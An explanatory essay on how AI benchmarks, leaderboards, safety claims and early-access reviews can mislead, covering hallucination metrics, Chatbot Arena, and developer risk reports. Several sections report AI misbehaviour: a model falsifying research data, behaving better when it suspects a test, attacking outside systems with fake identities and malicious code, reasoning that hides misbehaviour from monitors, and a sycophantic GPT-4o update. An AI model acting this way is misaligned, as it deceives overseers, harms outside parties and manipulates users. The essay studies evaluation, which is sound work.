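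SemiAnalysis gains commercially if readers treat GDPx as the authority on which model is best. It sells a newsletter, and only paying subscribers can read the full article on these results. The article advertises jobs on the project and describes the next version as a candidate for the world's best benchmark. The company also has a reputation to protect, because earlier in 2026 it predicted the decline of Google's Gemini models. Kan and colleagues admit that the prediction was wrong, though they still call Gemini overrated. There is no sign that these interests affected the scores, but they are a reason to give the scores more weight than the commentary.

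### Errors in the tests themselves

All of these rankings depend on the underlying tests being sound. Epoch now has a programme for auditing benchmarks, which Stewart (2026) listed in *The Epoch Brief* among Epoch's October projects. In the latest results, which Mantell and Stewart reported later that month, Epoch graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed. It couldn't reach a verdict on four others because there wasn't enough information about them.

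Only one of the eight passed, but this doesn't mean that seven in eight of all benchmarks are bad. Epoch may have started with the ones it doubted, and a poorly documented test can still be a good one. Epoch also makes benchmarks that compete with those it reviews, but it has been open about its own mistakes, including those in FrontierMath.

Wrong answers in a benchmark's answer key limit how high a good model can score. If 10% of the answers are wrong, a model that gets every question right will score only 90%. Two models that would get 90% and 80% on a correct key will get roughly 81% and 72%, so the gap shrinks. A score well above 90% would suggest that the model has seen the key, because it is unlikely to match that many wrong answers otherwise.

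Artificial Analysis found faults of this kind in its own index. In September it corrected errors in the answer key of a test on long documents, and changed a coding test that could fail correct programs for running slowly. In October it revised its knowledge test, and models scored 2 points lower on average. Some of that drop may come from removing questions that had become too easy.

Keeping a test private protects it against contamination but prevents outsiders from finding its mistakes. Artificial Analysis tries to address this for its knowledge test by publishing a sample of questions, chosen so that models perform about as well on them as on the private ones. Anyone can check the sample for bad questions. Developers could also train on it, but the index doesn't use those questions.

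## Claims about honesty, hallucination and safety

Artificial Analysis lets outsiders inspect at least a sample of its knowledge test, but developers rarely offer that much when they claim that a model is honest or safe. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra as the world's most intelligent and aligned model, where "aligned" roughly means that a model does what its developers and users intend. Its launch table has six rows of alignment results, all from tests that OpenAI built or adapted itself. Only one row includes other companies' models, so the other five can't support a claim about the world's models. In the row that does, a test of safe computer use, Astra had a failure rate of 2.4% and Claude Fable 5.1 had 9.5%.

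Outsiders would have trouble checking claims about honesty, hallucination and safety even if they had access to the tests. People agree less about what counts as honest or safe behaviour than about what counts as a right answer to a mathematics problem. The worst failures are also rare, so a tester may need thousands of trials to see one.

### What a hallucination rate counts

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. On OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark, Astra's rate was 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 12.2%. The figures for this benchmark changed briefly on launch day. On AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test run by Artificial Analysis, Astra's rate was 51% and Sol's was 92%. The rates from the two tests are not directly comparable because they have different denominators.

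Artificial Analysis calculates its rate as

$$H = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}$$

The formula leaves out right answers, so a rate of 51% means that when Astra fails to give the right answer, it gives a wrong one about half the time and otherwise mostly responds that it doesn't know. It doesn't mean that half of all Astra's answers are false.

Here is an invented example in which two models answer the same 1,000 questions.

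| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old | 867 | 122 | 11 | 12.2% | 92% |
| New | 918 | 42 | 40 | 4.2% | 51% |

All four published figures come from the same set of answers, but the new model looks nearly three times as good by one measure and less than twice as good by the other.

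The real tests also have different questions, and OpenAI's may not be about factual knowledge. OpenAI lists the test under alignment and doesn't define it. Elsewhere in the post, OpenAI describes a test in which Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities, such as what tools it can use. The ratio of 12.2 to 4.2 is 2.9, so this is probably the same test. If so, it measures something different from the hallucination section of the system card, which covers factual errors in ordinary conversations.

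For the system card, OpenAI used past ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a mistake. It measured how often a response contained any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. The first measure depends heavily on the length of the response. If each factual claim has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a response with five claims contains an error 5% of the time, and one with 50 claims 39% of the time.

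Choosing conversations this way can also favour the new model. Suppose an old and a new model each make mistakes on 10% of questions, but on different ones. A test built only from the old model's mistakes will make the new model look far better, although they are equally reliable. OpenAI acknowledges this problem for one of its jailbreak tests, which measure resistance to prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. The prompts in that test were designed to defeat earlier models, so OpenAI expected those models to do badly. For the hallucination test, OpenAI doesn't say how many of the flagged conversations came from Sol, so the size of any such bias is unknown.

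When Artificial Analysis (2025) announced AA-Omniscience, it argued that most benchmarks encourage guessing because a wrong answer scores no lower than declining to answer. The test's main score therefore subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones.

Models can get about the same score even if their hallucination rates differ widely. On a leaderboard that Artificial Analysis published after Astra's release, Fable 5.1 scored 43 and got 67% of the questions right, so it must have got about 24% wrong, which makes its hallucination rate about 73%. Astra also scored 43 at Xhigh effort. If it scored about the same at Max, its 51% hallucination rate there implies that it got about 62% right and 19% wrong. Fable seems to know more but also to make up more, so users might reasonably prefer it if they check every answer and Astra if they can't.

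A low hallucination rate alone is not a good reason to choose a model. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, has the lowest rate on the leaderboard, 1%, presumably because it declines nearly every question it can't answer.

Outsiders' claims about hallucination can be just as misleading. *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was 'Nerfed'* (Okoth, 2026) describes a popular post claiming that the model's hallucinations had risen by 98%. The post compared two tests of different sizes, and the model's results had hardly changed on the tasks that both included.

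### Failures too rare to see

A model that deletes a customer's data once in a thousand tasks will look perfect in most small tests. If it fails with probability p on each run, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

So after 100 clean runs, a tester can be fairly confident only that the failure rate is below 3%.

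Apollo Research, a third-party evaluator that looks for deception by AI models, ran enough trials of Astra to find a rare failure. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%) of a simulated research task, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. With only 100 runs of Astra, Apollo would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsified data.

OpenAI looked for rare failures on a larger scale. In a simulation, both models continued 54,218 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, and an AI monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking. Astra got 34 flags and Sol got 73. The gap is almost four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Astra's rate would still mean about 630 flags in a million tasks.

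However, the monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehaviour. Some of the drop could therefore come from the monitor missing more misbehaviour. OpenAI argues that highly destructive actions are usually obvious even without the reasoning, which would limit the problem for the worst cases but not for subtler ones.

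Models can also behave better because a situation looks like a test. In 50.6% of Apollo's samples at Max effort, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction. OpenAI tried to address this in its own simulation by leaving out tasks where either model wrote that it might be in a test, and Astra still got about 57% fewer serious flags. But this can't exclude cases where a model detects a possible test without writing that down.

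The wording of a test can matter more than the number of trials. OpenAI's honeypot test gives a model very hard hacking tasks and includes a tempting target outside the permitted area. Astra never attacked that target. Britain's AI Security Institute built a different simulation, in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident, and Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. Its methods included creating fake identities and submitting malicious code to other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

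The institute couldn't tell how much Astra's frequent suspicion that the environment was fake affected these results. Still, the institute's test is a good reason not to treat OpenAI's 0% as a general rate. OpenAI added a similar warning to the system card six days after the launch.

A developer can also miss failures that have already happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but an error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts in July. It found the fourth in August, when staff gathering material for an outside review by METR came across transcripts the first search had missed. The company then searched about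 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. That result is fairly reassuring, but Anthropic might not have found the fourth case if it hadn't been preparing for the review.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, despite evidence from ordinary use that something was wrong with the update. It made the model sycophantic, meaning that the model told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

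Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, in which it gave the update to a small share of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. OpenAI also has experts talk to each model before release, which staff informally call "vibe checks". Some of these experts said the updated model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.

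OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over a vague complaint and released the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, users' reactions and internal signals showed clearly that the model wasn't behaving as intended. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to change its training, add safeguards and let more users test models before release. Willison (2025) called this account "relatively thin" but welcomed the second, from May 2, and compared it to a good report on a technical outage.

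In its second account, OpenAI gave a more specific cause. Models are trained to produce responses that earn a high reward, and OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Other changes that had looked helpful individually may have made the problem worse in combination. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that isolated the causes.

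If this explanation is right, the A/B test was almost bound to miss the fault. People tend to like agreeable answers in the short term, so a sycophantic model will do well in a test of whether they like it. A larger test would have made the company more confident in the wrong conclusion. The expert testers' unease was valuable because it didn't depend on whether users liked the answers.

Testers' impressions shouldn't always override the numbers, though. OpenAI hasn't said how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine, and we know about this case because it went badly. Suppose that one update in 20 is seriously flawed, and that testers complain about 80% of the flawed ones and 20% of the good ones. Then only about 17% of the updates they complain about are flawed. That is too low to justify cancelling every such update but high enough to justify a few more days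 of testing, especially for a product that 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI could have asked the testers what felt wrong, and might then have run a quick test for flattery.

OpenAI said it would treat problems with honesty, reliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even if they were hard to measure and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early and announce even subtle changes. Outsiders can't easily check how the company weighs a tester's doubts before a release. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) set out to compare OpenAI's public statements on sycophancy with what it had done.

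### A right conclusion with weak support

Developers make their broadest safety claims about catastrophes that haven't happened, so there is no failure rate to measure. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means acting against the intentions of the people responsible for them. It reasoned that the models probably lacked strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment it hadn't noticed was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm that misaligned models might attempt.

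Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

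It is reasonable to accept a conclusion while rejecting most of the arguments for it, because one good argument is enough. A catastrophe of this kind requires a model that is able to cause one, tries to, and gets past the safeguards. The table gives an invented probability for each step, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

| Case | Able | Tries | Gets past safeguards | Overall risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
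| Today's model, developer's estimate | 1% | 20% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Today's model, sceptical reviewer | 1% | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| Stronger model, developer's estimate | 50% | 20% | 50% | 5% |
| Stronger model, sceptical reviewer | 50% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The reviewer gives the developer no credit for alignment or safeguards and still estimates a fairly low risk for today's model. For the stronger model, the two estimates are 45 points apart, and evidence about alignment and safeguards becomes crucial. METR's agreement therefore doesn't automatically extend to the models Anthropic has released since. The argument from limited capabilities has a gap even for the July models, because Anthropic lists as a limitation of its report that they might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes.

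Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they didn't test the models or safeguards themselves for it. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or removed any part of it. METR says that Anthropic removed nothing and that the conclusions didn't change during the company's review. The published criticism is harsh enough to suggest that Anthropic didn't use its veto to protect its image in this case.

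METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives a similarly mixed verdict on another part of the same report, on the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) found that the corresponding section of Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

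METR had extensive access to private data for the later review, which made its work harder for others to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR also says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

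## Blind public votes and variants tested in private

The site Chatbot Arena gets its evidence from blind votes by the public, whereas METR could examine Anthropic's risk evidence only because Anthropic gave it access. Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, later took the name LMArena, and is now a company called Arena.

### From votes to ratings

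*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of the site's votes, describes how a comparison, or "battle", works. The site chooses two models and shows their answers to a visitor's prompt side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation and then votes that A is better, B is better, they tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes that people cast after seeing the names don't count towards the ranking.

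The site originally used the Elo method and now uses the closely related Bradley-Terry model, which looks for the set of ratings that best fits all the votes together. If R is a model's rating and a tie counts as half a win, the expected share of wins for model A against model B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points gives 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), so A should win about 64% of the time.

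The leading models are much closer than that. In the first week of September, Claude Fable 5 ranked first with 1507 points and Qwen3.8 Max ranked 22nd with 1480, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026) from the Chinese news site IT之家. By the formula, voters would prefer Fable 5 to Qwen3.8 Max about 54% of the time.

Some of these gaps are smaller than the chance error. For two evenly matched models, the share of wins over n votes has a standard error of 0.5/√n, and each rating point corresponds to about 0.144 percentage points of that share. The standard error of a rating is therefore about 347/√n points. Fable 5 had 27,189 votes, which gives a standard error of 2.1 points. Two standard errors is a margin of about 4 points either way, and the site reported 5. Claude Opus 4.6 was only two points behind, too close to tell from the votes which was better. Arena now publishes a "rank spread" with each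 rank, showing the best and worst places consistent with the margins of error.

Opus 4.6 had been on the site since February. Fable 5.1 joined in September and was third with a score of 1504. So voters showed no clear preference for a model seven months newer. One likely reason is that both models answer most visitors' requests well, so voters choose by taste.

### What blinding removes and what it leaves

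Blinding prevents voters from favouring a model because of its brand or an impressive launch post, unless they recognise the model. Some visitors try to get around this by asking the models who they are. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the site strengthened its filter for such conversations in July 2025, and that these conversations made up less than 4% of votes.

Deliberate cheating is harder to rule out. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) cites Huang and colleagues, who found that an attacker could accurately identify which model wrote an answer. It also cites Min and colleagues, who found that a few hundred rigged votes among 1.7 million could significantly change the top of the ranking. In September 2025, the site began removing votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns.

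Even honest voters may prefer an answer because it is long, neatly formatted or flattering. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o had the same weakness, since people liked the sycophantic version. Voters also choose what to ask, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an audit of the site, notes that its users lean towards software developers. In one released sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions were about Star Trek and none mentioned Chaucer.

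The votes do contain information about quality. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a paper by the site's founders, found that the votes agreed well with expert raters' judgements. But the site then had about 240,000 votes and much weaker models, whose mistakes were probably easier for an ordinary visitor to spot.

In August 2024, the research group that then ran the site tried to separate style from substance. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes adding the style of the answers to the rating calculation. For length alone, the model is

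$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{1-P(A)} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma\, z, \qquad z = \frac{L_A - L_B}{L_A + L_B}$$

Here P(A) is the probability that A wins, β is a model's strength, L is the length of its answer in tokens, and γ is the effect of length, estimated from the votes. (LMSYS also rescales z.) Dividing by the total length makes the difference proportional, so 40 tokens against 20 counts for much more than 520 against 500. If longer answers win more often than expected from the models' strengths, γ is positive, and a model gets less credit for winning with a long answer. The full version has similar terms for headings, bold text and lists.

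Length affected votes about eight times as much as any formatting feature. After adjustment for length and formatting, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. This fits a complaint by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, reported by The Decoder. He said a Gemini model that ranked far above all others had disappointed him when he used it, while Claude 3.5 ranked much lower but was among the best he had tried. Length and formatting may have influenced the voters, though brand may also have influenced Karpathy, who knew which models he was using.

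The adjustment can also remove real merit. An answer that explains its reasoning is longer, and the explanation may make it better. LMSYS acknowledged that its analysis didn't account for this, and said it hoped to run randomised trials on the effects of length and formatting. The adjustment also corrects only for features that someone has thought to measure. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later introduced a similar adjustment for emotional tone. In May 2026, the site started counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles, and found two more biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier answers in the chat. The site now corrects for both.

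### The Llama 4 Maverick case

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, in April 2025. Its launch text, which Willison reproduced, advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena for "an experimental chat version". According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, that version ranked second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. The downloadable version was different, and users noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers of the version on LMArena.

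LMArena published more than 2,000 of the battles so that people could see what voters had liked. The Decoder (2025) reported that the experimental version consistently wrote longer, more formatted answers with frequent emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to people. The site then tested the released version, which ranked below older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro (Wiggers, *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models*).

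Meta denied inflating its scores. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that the company said it experimented with all kinds of versions, and points out that the site did not specifically forbid customised models. Meta had also used the word "experimental" in the launch text and in the model's name. But a reader of the launch text would reasonably have taken the score of 1417 as evidence about the model on offer, and it was poor evidence of how that model performed.

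Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, blamed differences between cloud services when outsiders had trouble reproducing Llama 4's results, according to Particle's *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*. Faulty hosting can lower scores a lot, as Epoch AI found with GLM-4.6, but hosting problems don't explain why Meta advertised the score of a version it hadn't released.

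Yann LeCun later admitted in an interview with the Financial Times that the results were "fudged". According to The Decoder, he explained that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was leaving on bad terms with parts of the company, which may have coloured his account, but the LMArena case shows that Meta used a different model for at least one benchmark.

### What private testing adds to a rating

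Singh and colleagues published their audit about three weeks after Llama 4 came out. According to Live Science's *AI benchmarking platform is helping top companies rig their model performances*, the audit used data from more than 2.8 million battles. The figure in a revised version of the audit is 2 million, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Eight of the thirteen authors worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise. They disclose this, and say they began the study because the site seemed to show one of Cohere's models too rarely.

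The site lets developers test unreleased models under code names. To find out which developers were doing this, Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 battles in early 2025 and recorded how the models identified themselves. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta in the weeks before Llama 4, 10 to Google and one to the small company Reka. Meta's total was 43 when they included the site's separate ranking for image understanding. Models can be wrong about who made them, but LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* didn't dispute the figure of 27.

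A developer that tests 27 variants and releases the one with the highest rating will probably release one whose rating is too high by chance. If all 27 are equally good, the highest rating will on average be about 2.0 standard errors too high, by the same calculation as for the best of several benchmark runs. With 3,000 votes per variant, the standard error is about 6.3 points, so the error would be about 13 points. With 1,000 votes per variant, it would be about 22 points. In September 2026, 13 points separated first place from eighth.

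Singh and colleagues also tested this on the site by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's model Aya Vision 8B without saying they were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the gap was ordinary noise because the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped. That is true, but a developer benefits from this noise if it can keep the higher score and discard the lower one.

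The two sides disagree more about the size of the benefit. In the revised paper's simulation, testing 20 variants raises the best score by about 50 points, although one summary box still has an earlier figure of about 100 points for 10 variants. In LMArena's simulation, the gain was about 11 points from 50 variants with 3,000 votes.

Most of this gap comes from different assumptions in the simulations. Singh and colleagues assumed that the variants differ in real strength, so choosing the best one also finds a better model. LMArena assumed identical variants, whose scores differ only by luck. For 50 identical variants, the calculation above gives about 14 points. Ties make results less variable than that calculation assumes, so LMArena's 11 points seems about right for luck alone.

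In *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators also criticised the first version of the simulation because it drew scores from a normal curve whose width the researchers had chosen themselves. The revised version generates battles and calculates ratings from them with the Bradley-Terry model. This answers part of the criticism, but the size of the gain still depends on how much the researchers assume the variants differ.

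LMArena argued that the luck disappears as new votes come in after the release. If the site pools old and new votes, a 13-point error from 3,000 private votes shrinks to about 8 points after 2,000 new votes and about 1 point after 27,000. So the error matters most around launch, when the developer is most likely to advertise the score.

Real differences between variants don't disappear. LMArena regards this as a benefit, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That argument is reasonable if the variant voters prefer is also the most useful one. The Maverick case gives reason to doubt that, since a version tuned to please voters did far better on the site than the version Meta released.

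Private testing also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of battles, while Reka's highest share was 3.3%. LMArena said it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

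LMArena also objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and put their share at 40.9%. The disagreement is mostly about which models count as open. The revised paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 38.6% when open-weight models are included.

To estimate how much the site's data helps a model, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model with different amounts of it. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, in which an AI judges answers to 500 prompts from the site. Against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the copy with no site data won 23.5% of comparisons, and the copy with 70% site data won 49.9%. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, they scored 66.5% and 65.9% respectively, so the extra data helped only with the kind of request people make on the site. LMArena objected that an AI judge isn't a human voter. The experiment makes some gain in a real rating likely, but it doesn't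 measure how large that gain would be.

LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine for Cohere in 2025. Singh and colleagues saw no private variants from academic groups and concluded that only some developers had known about the option.

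### The rules and the business in 2026

Singh and colleagues recommended five changes. The table compares them with the site's current rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommended change | Arena's current rule |
| --- | --- |
| Publish the score of every variant, with no withdrawals | Developers get the results privately, and can withdraw an unreleased variant during testing |
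| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Developers can test several, subject to the site's capacity |
| Retire open and closed models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Show models more often when their ratings are uncertain | Public models usually have an equal chance of appearing, with some adjustments |
| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list |

Developers can therefore still test many variants and release the best. The main protection against lucky scores is a "preliminary" label, which LMArena introduced in September 2025 for models that developers had tested anonymously before release. LMArena had originally planned to apply the label only when a developer tested more than ten variants at once, and to remove it after 2,000 new votes. The actual label applies more widely, but the rules don't specify how many new votes are needed to remove it.

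Arena has responded more firmly to the problem in the Maverick case. A developer that wants a score on the ranking before the full release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the same as the one it will release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the right one. The April version of the rules, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still let developers choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model gets before a conversation. The current version no longer mentions this option.

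In October 2026 the site also began to rank models by an Alignment Index, which is based on how often models working as agents take unauthorised actions, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely report that they have finished a task. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports that several OpenAI models were near the top of the first version, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth. Anthropic's models had taken the first three places in the September vote ranking, so votes may be a poor guide to which models people can trust as agents.

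Arena now earns money from companies whose models it ranks. It sells detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this service had brought the company's annualised revenue to $100 million by June 2026. In October, investors valued the company at $3.1 billion. Arena describes itself as a neutral third party and has published its ranking code and a fraction of its votes. But it shares the results of private tests only with the developer, so outsiders can't check how many variants a paying customer tested before choosing one to release.

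## Who gets early access and how that shapes their reports

Visitors to Arena vote on unreleased models without knowing who made them, but early-access testers know because the developer picked them and gave them the model. Early-access testers write many of the reviews that appear within minutes of a launch, and the launch post quotes some of them. A sincere tester can still leave readers expecting more than they will get, because the developer decides who tests the model, for how long and in which version.

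### The GPT-5 preview

In late July 2025, OpenAI invited five software developers to its headquarters for a "preview event". They were Claire Vo, Theo Browne, Ben Hylak, Shawn Wang and Simon Willison. Willison had to sign a non-disclosure agreement and a video release, and could only guess that the event was about GPT-5 or OpenAI's open-weight models. OpenAI gave all five early access and paid for a couple of hours in which they tried the new models while a professional crew filmed them. The footage went into a video for the launch on August 7. Most of Willison's part was about pelicans, because he tests every model by asking it to draw one riding a bicycle.

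On launch day, Willison (2025) published a review of GPT-5 with a note about the event and the payment. He had used the model for two weeks and called it his new favourite, though not a dramatic departure from earlier ones. In *About me*, he lists the payment as the only one he has accepted from a company that makes language models. He says OpenAI's only condition on what he wrote afterwards was that he keep to the embargo.

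At the end of August, Willison added that OpenAI had changed the preview models several times during those two weeks, which made it harder for him to evaluate the one it released. A disclosure of payment would not have revealed this problem. Some of his experience was with models that nobody else would ever use, although two weeks is a long test for a launch-day review.

Browne, who makes videos about AI, was much more enthusiastic. According to *Don't learn the wrong lesson*, a blog post from the week after the launch, he loved GPT-5, but many other people hated it, and some of them called him a shill (a paid promoter posing as an independent reviewer). He responded with a second video, saying that the released GPT-5 differed from the one he had tested.

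He may well be right, since Willison's account confirms that the previews kept changing. A reader who commented on Mowshowitz's round-up of reactions, *GPT-5s Are Alive*, also noticed a difference, preferring the creative writing of Horizon Alpha, an early variant of GPT-5 offered under a code name. On launch day, a fault in ChatGPT sent most prompts to a weaker model, so many of Browne's critics had probably not used the model he praised. But Willison also used the changing previews, and he still thought the released model was excellent three weeks later.

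*Don't learn the wrong lesson* offers another explanation, that taking part in the launch made Browne like the model more, though he denied it. The blogger admits to a similar weakness, having been far more excited recording a podcast in a special room at a conference than on an ordinary call. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because Willison went to the same event on the same terms and wrote a measured review. The event might still have made both of them somewhat more positive than they would have been at home. Testing this would require testers who got the same preview without the trip, the payment or the cameras.

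### Invitations, terms and versions

Readers can't easily judge how the invitations affect the reviews, because they can find the reviews but not a list of the people the developer chose not to invite. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford complained about early testers who would call any model good. The people Wildeford trusted, who had a record of judging models well in their own fields, were less impressed. The mathematician Daniel Litt saw no noticeable improvement in mathematical work, and the forecaster Jesse Richardson didn't find GPT-5 good at predicting elections.

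A developer can get favorable reviews without asking for them by inviting people who liked its earlier models. Testers who want another invitation also have a reason to soften their criticism. Vo, one of the five at the GPT-5 event, had weeks of early access to a later OpenAI model and reviewed it in a podcast episode, *GPT 5.5 just did what no other model could*. OpenAI might have given Vo access again because it rewards praise, or because it keeps inviting people who test models on real work and have an audience. To tell which, we would have to know whom it stopped inviting and why.

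Reviewers can also lose early access for reasons that aren't made public. Anthropic gave Willison a preview of a coding product in 2025 but did not give him early access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

Some invitations are more for promotion than for testing. OpenAI's August 2026 retreat for online creators, for example, combined ChatGPT workshops with beekeeping and farm-to-table dinners (Sataua, 2026, *OpenAI wanted a feel-good influencer trip. It created a ‘comms disaster’ instead*).

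The terms of early access vary a lot, even for a single reviewer. These are some that Willison disclosed in 2025.

| Product | What he received | Terms he mentioned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, from OpenAI | About two weeks' access, and payment for a couple of hours | Non-disclosure agreement, video release and embargo |
| DGX Spark, a desktop AI computer from Nvidia | A preview unit | Embargo; no payment and no influence on the review |
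| Copilot CLI, a coding tool from GitHub | A preview at a Microsoft event, with flight, hotel and some dinners | No payment for his time |
| Claude Code for web, from Anthropic | Access over a weekend | None |

He adds that previews often come with free credits. Without them, a tester may not be able to test an expensive model thoroughly. The education writer Stephen Downes, recommending Mollick's review of Fable 5.2, said he couldn't afford to use the model for more than a few minutes at a time. He couldn't repeat any of the tests, so he relied on Mollick's honesty, which he thought was fair. Testers with free credits may also care less than paying users about whether a slightly better answer is worth several times the price.

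Because of embargoes, the early reviews all appear before other people can check them. But the secrecy also makes testers less likely to copy each other's opinions, since they can't discuss the model in public. Staff at bolt.new, a company that had early access to Claude Opus 4.6, held back their first impressions even from colleagues for this reason.

How long an early tester uses a model can change their review. Shumer got access to GPT-5 on July 21, 2025, and was disappointed at first, comparing it to "GPT-4.2 at best". His view changed only after about a week of using it for his daily work, so a review written after two days would have been quite negative. He may have learned what the model was good for, but OpenAI may also have replaced it with a better version during that week.

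Some differences between the tested version and the released one are intentional. Anthropic explains in *Behind the model launch* (2026) that selected customers get pre-production models days before a release and that their feedback directly shapes the version it ships. This is good for the product, but an early report can be out of date when it appears. A fault a tester describes may be gone, and a fix for one customer's complaint may have changed something another customer liked.

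### What Mollick and Every publish

Mollick discloses his early access to Fable 5.2 in the first sentence of his review, with a footnote. The disclosure is well placed because readers see it in the same sentence as the first praise. He also quotes several of his prompts. One asked the model to create "the most impressive thing I can share with people" when it launched. The model made a short film entirely with code, without further feedback.

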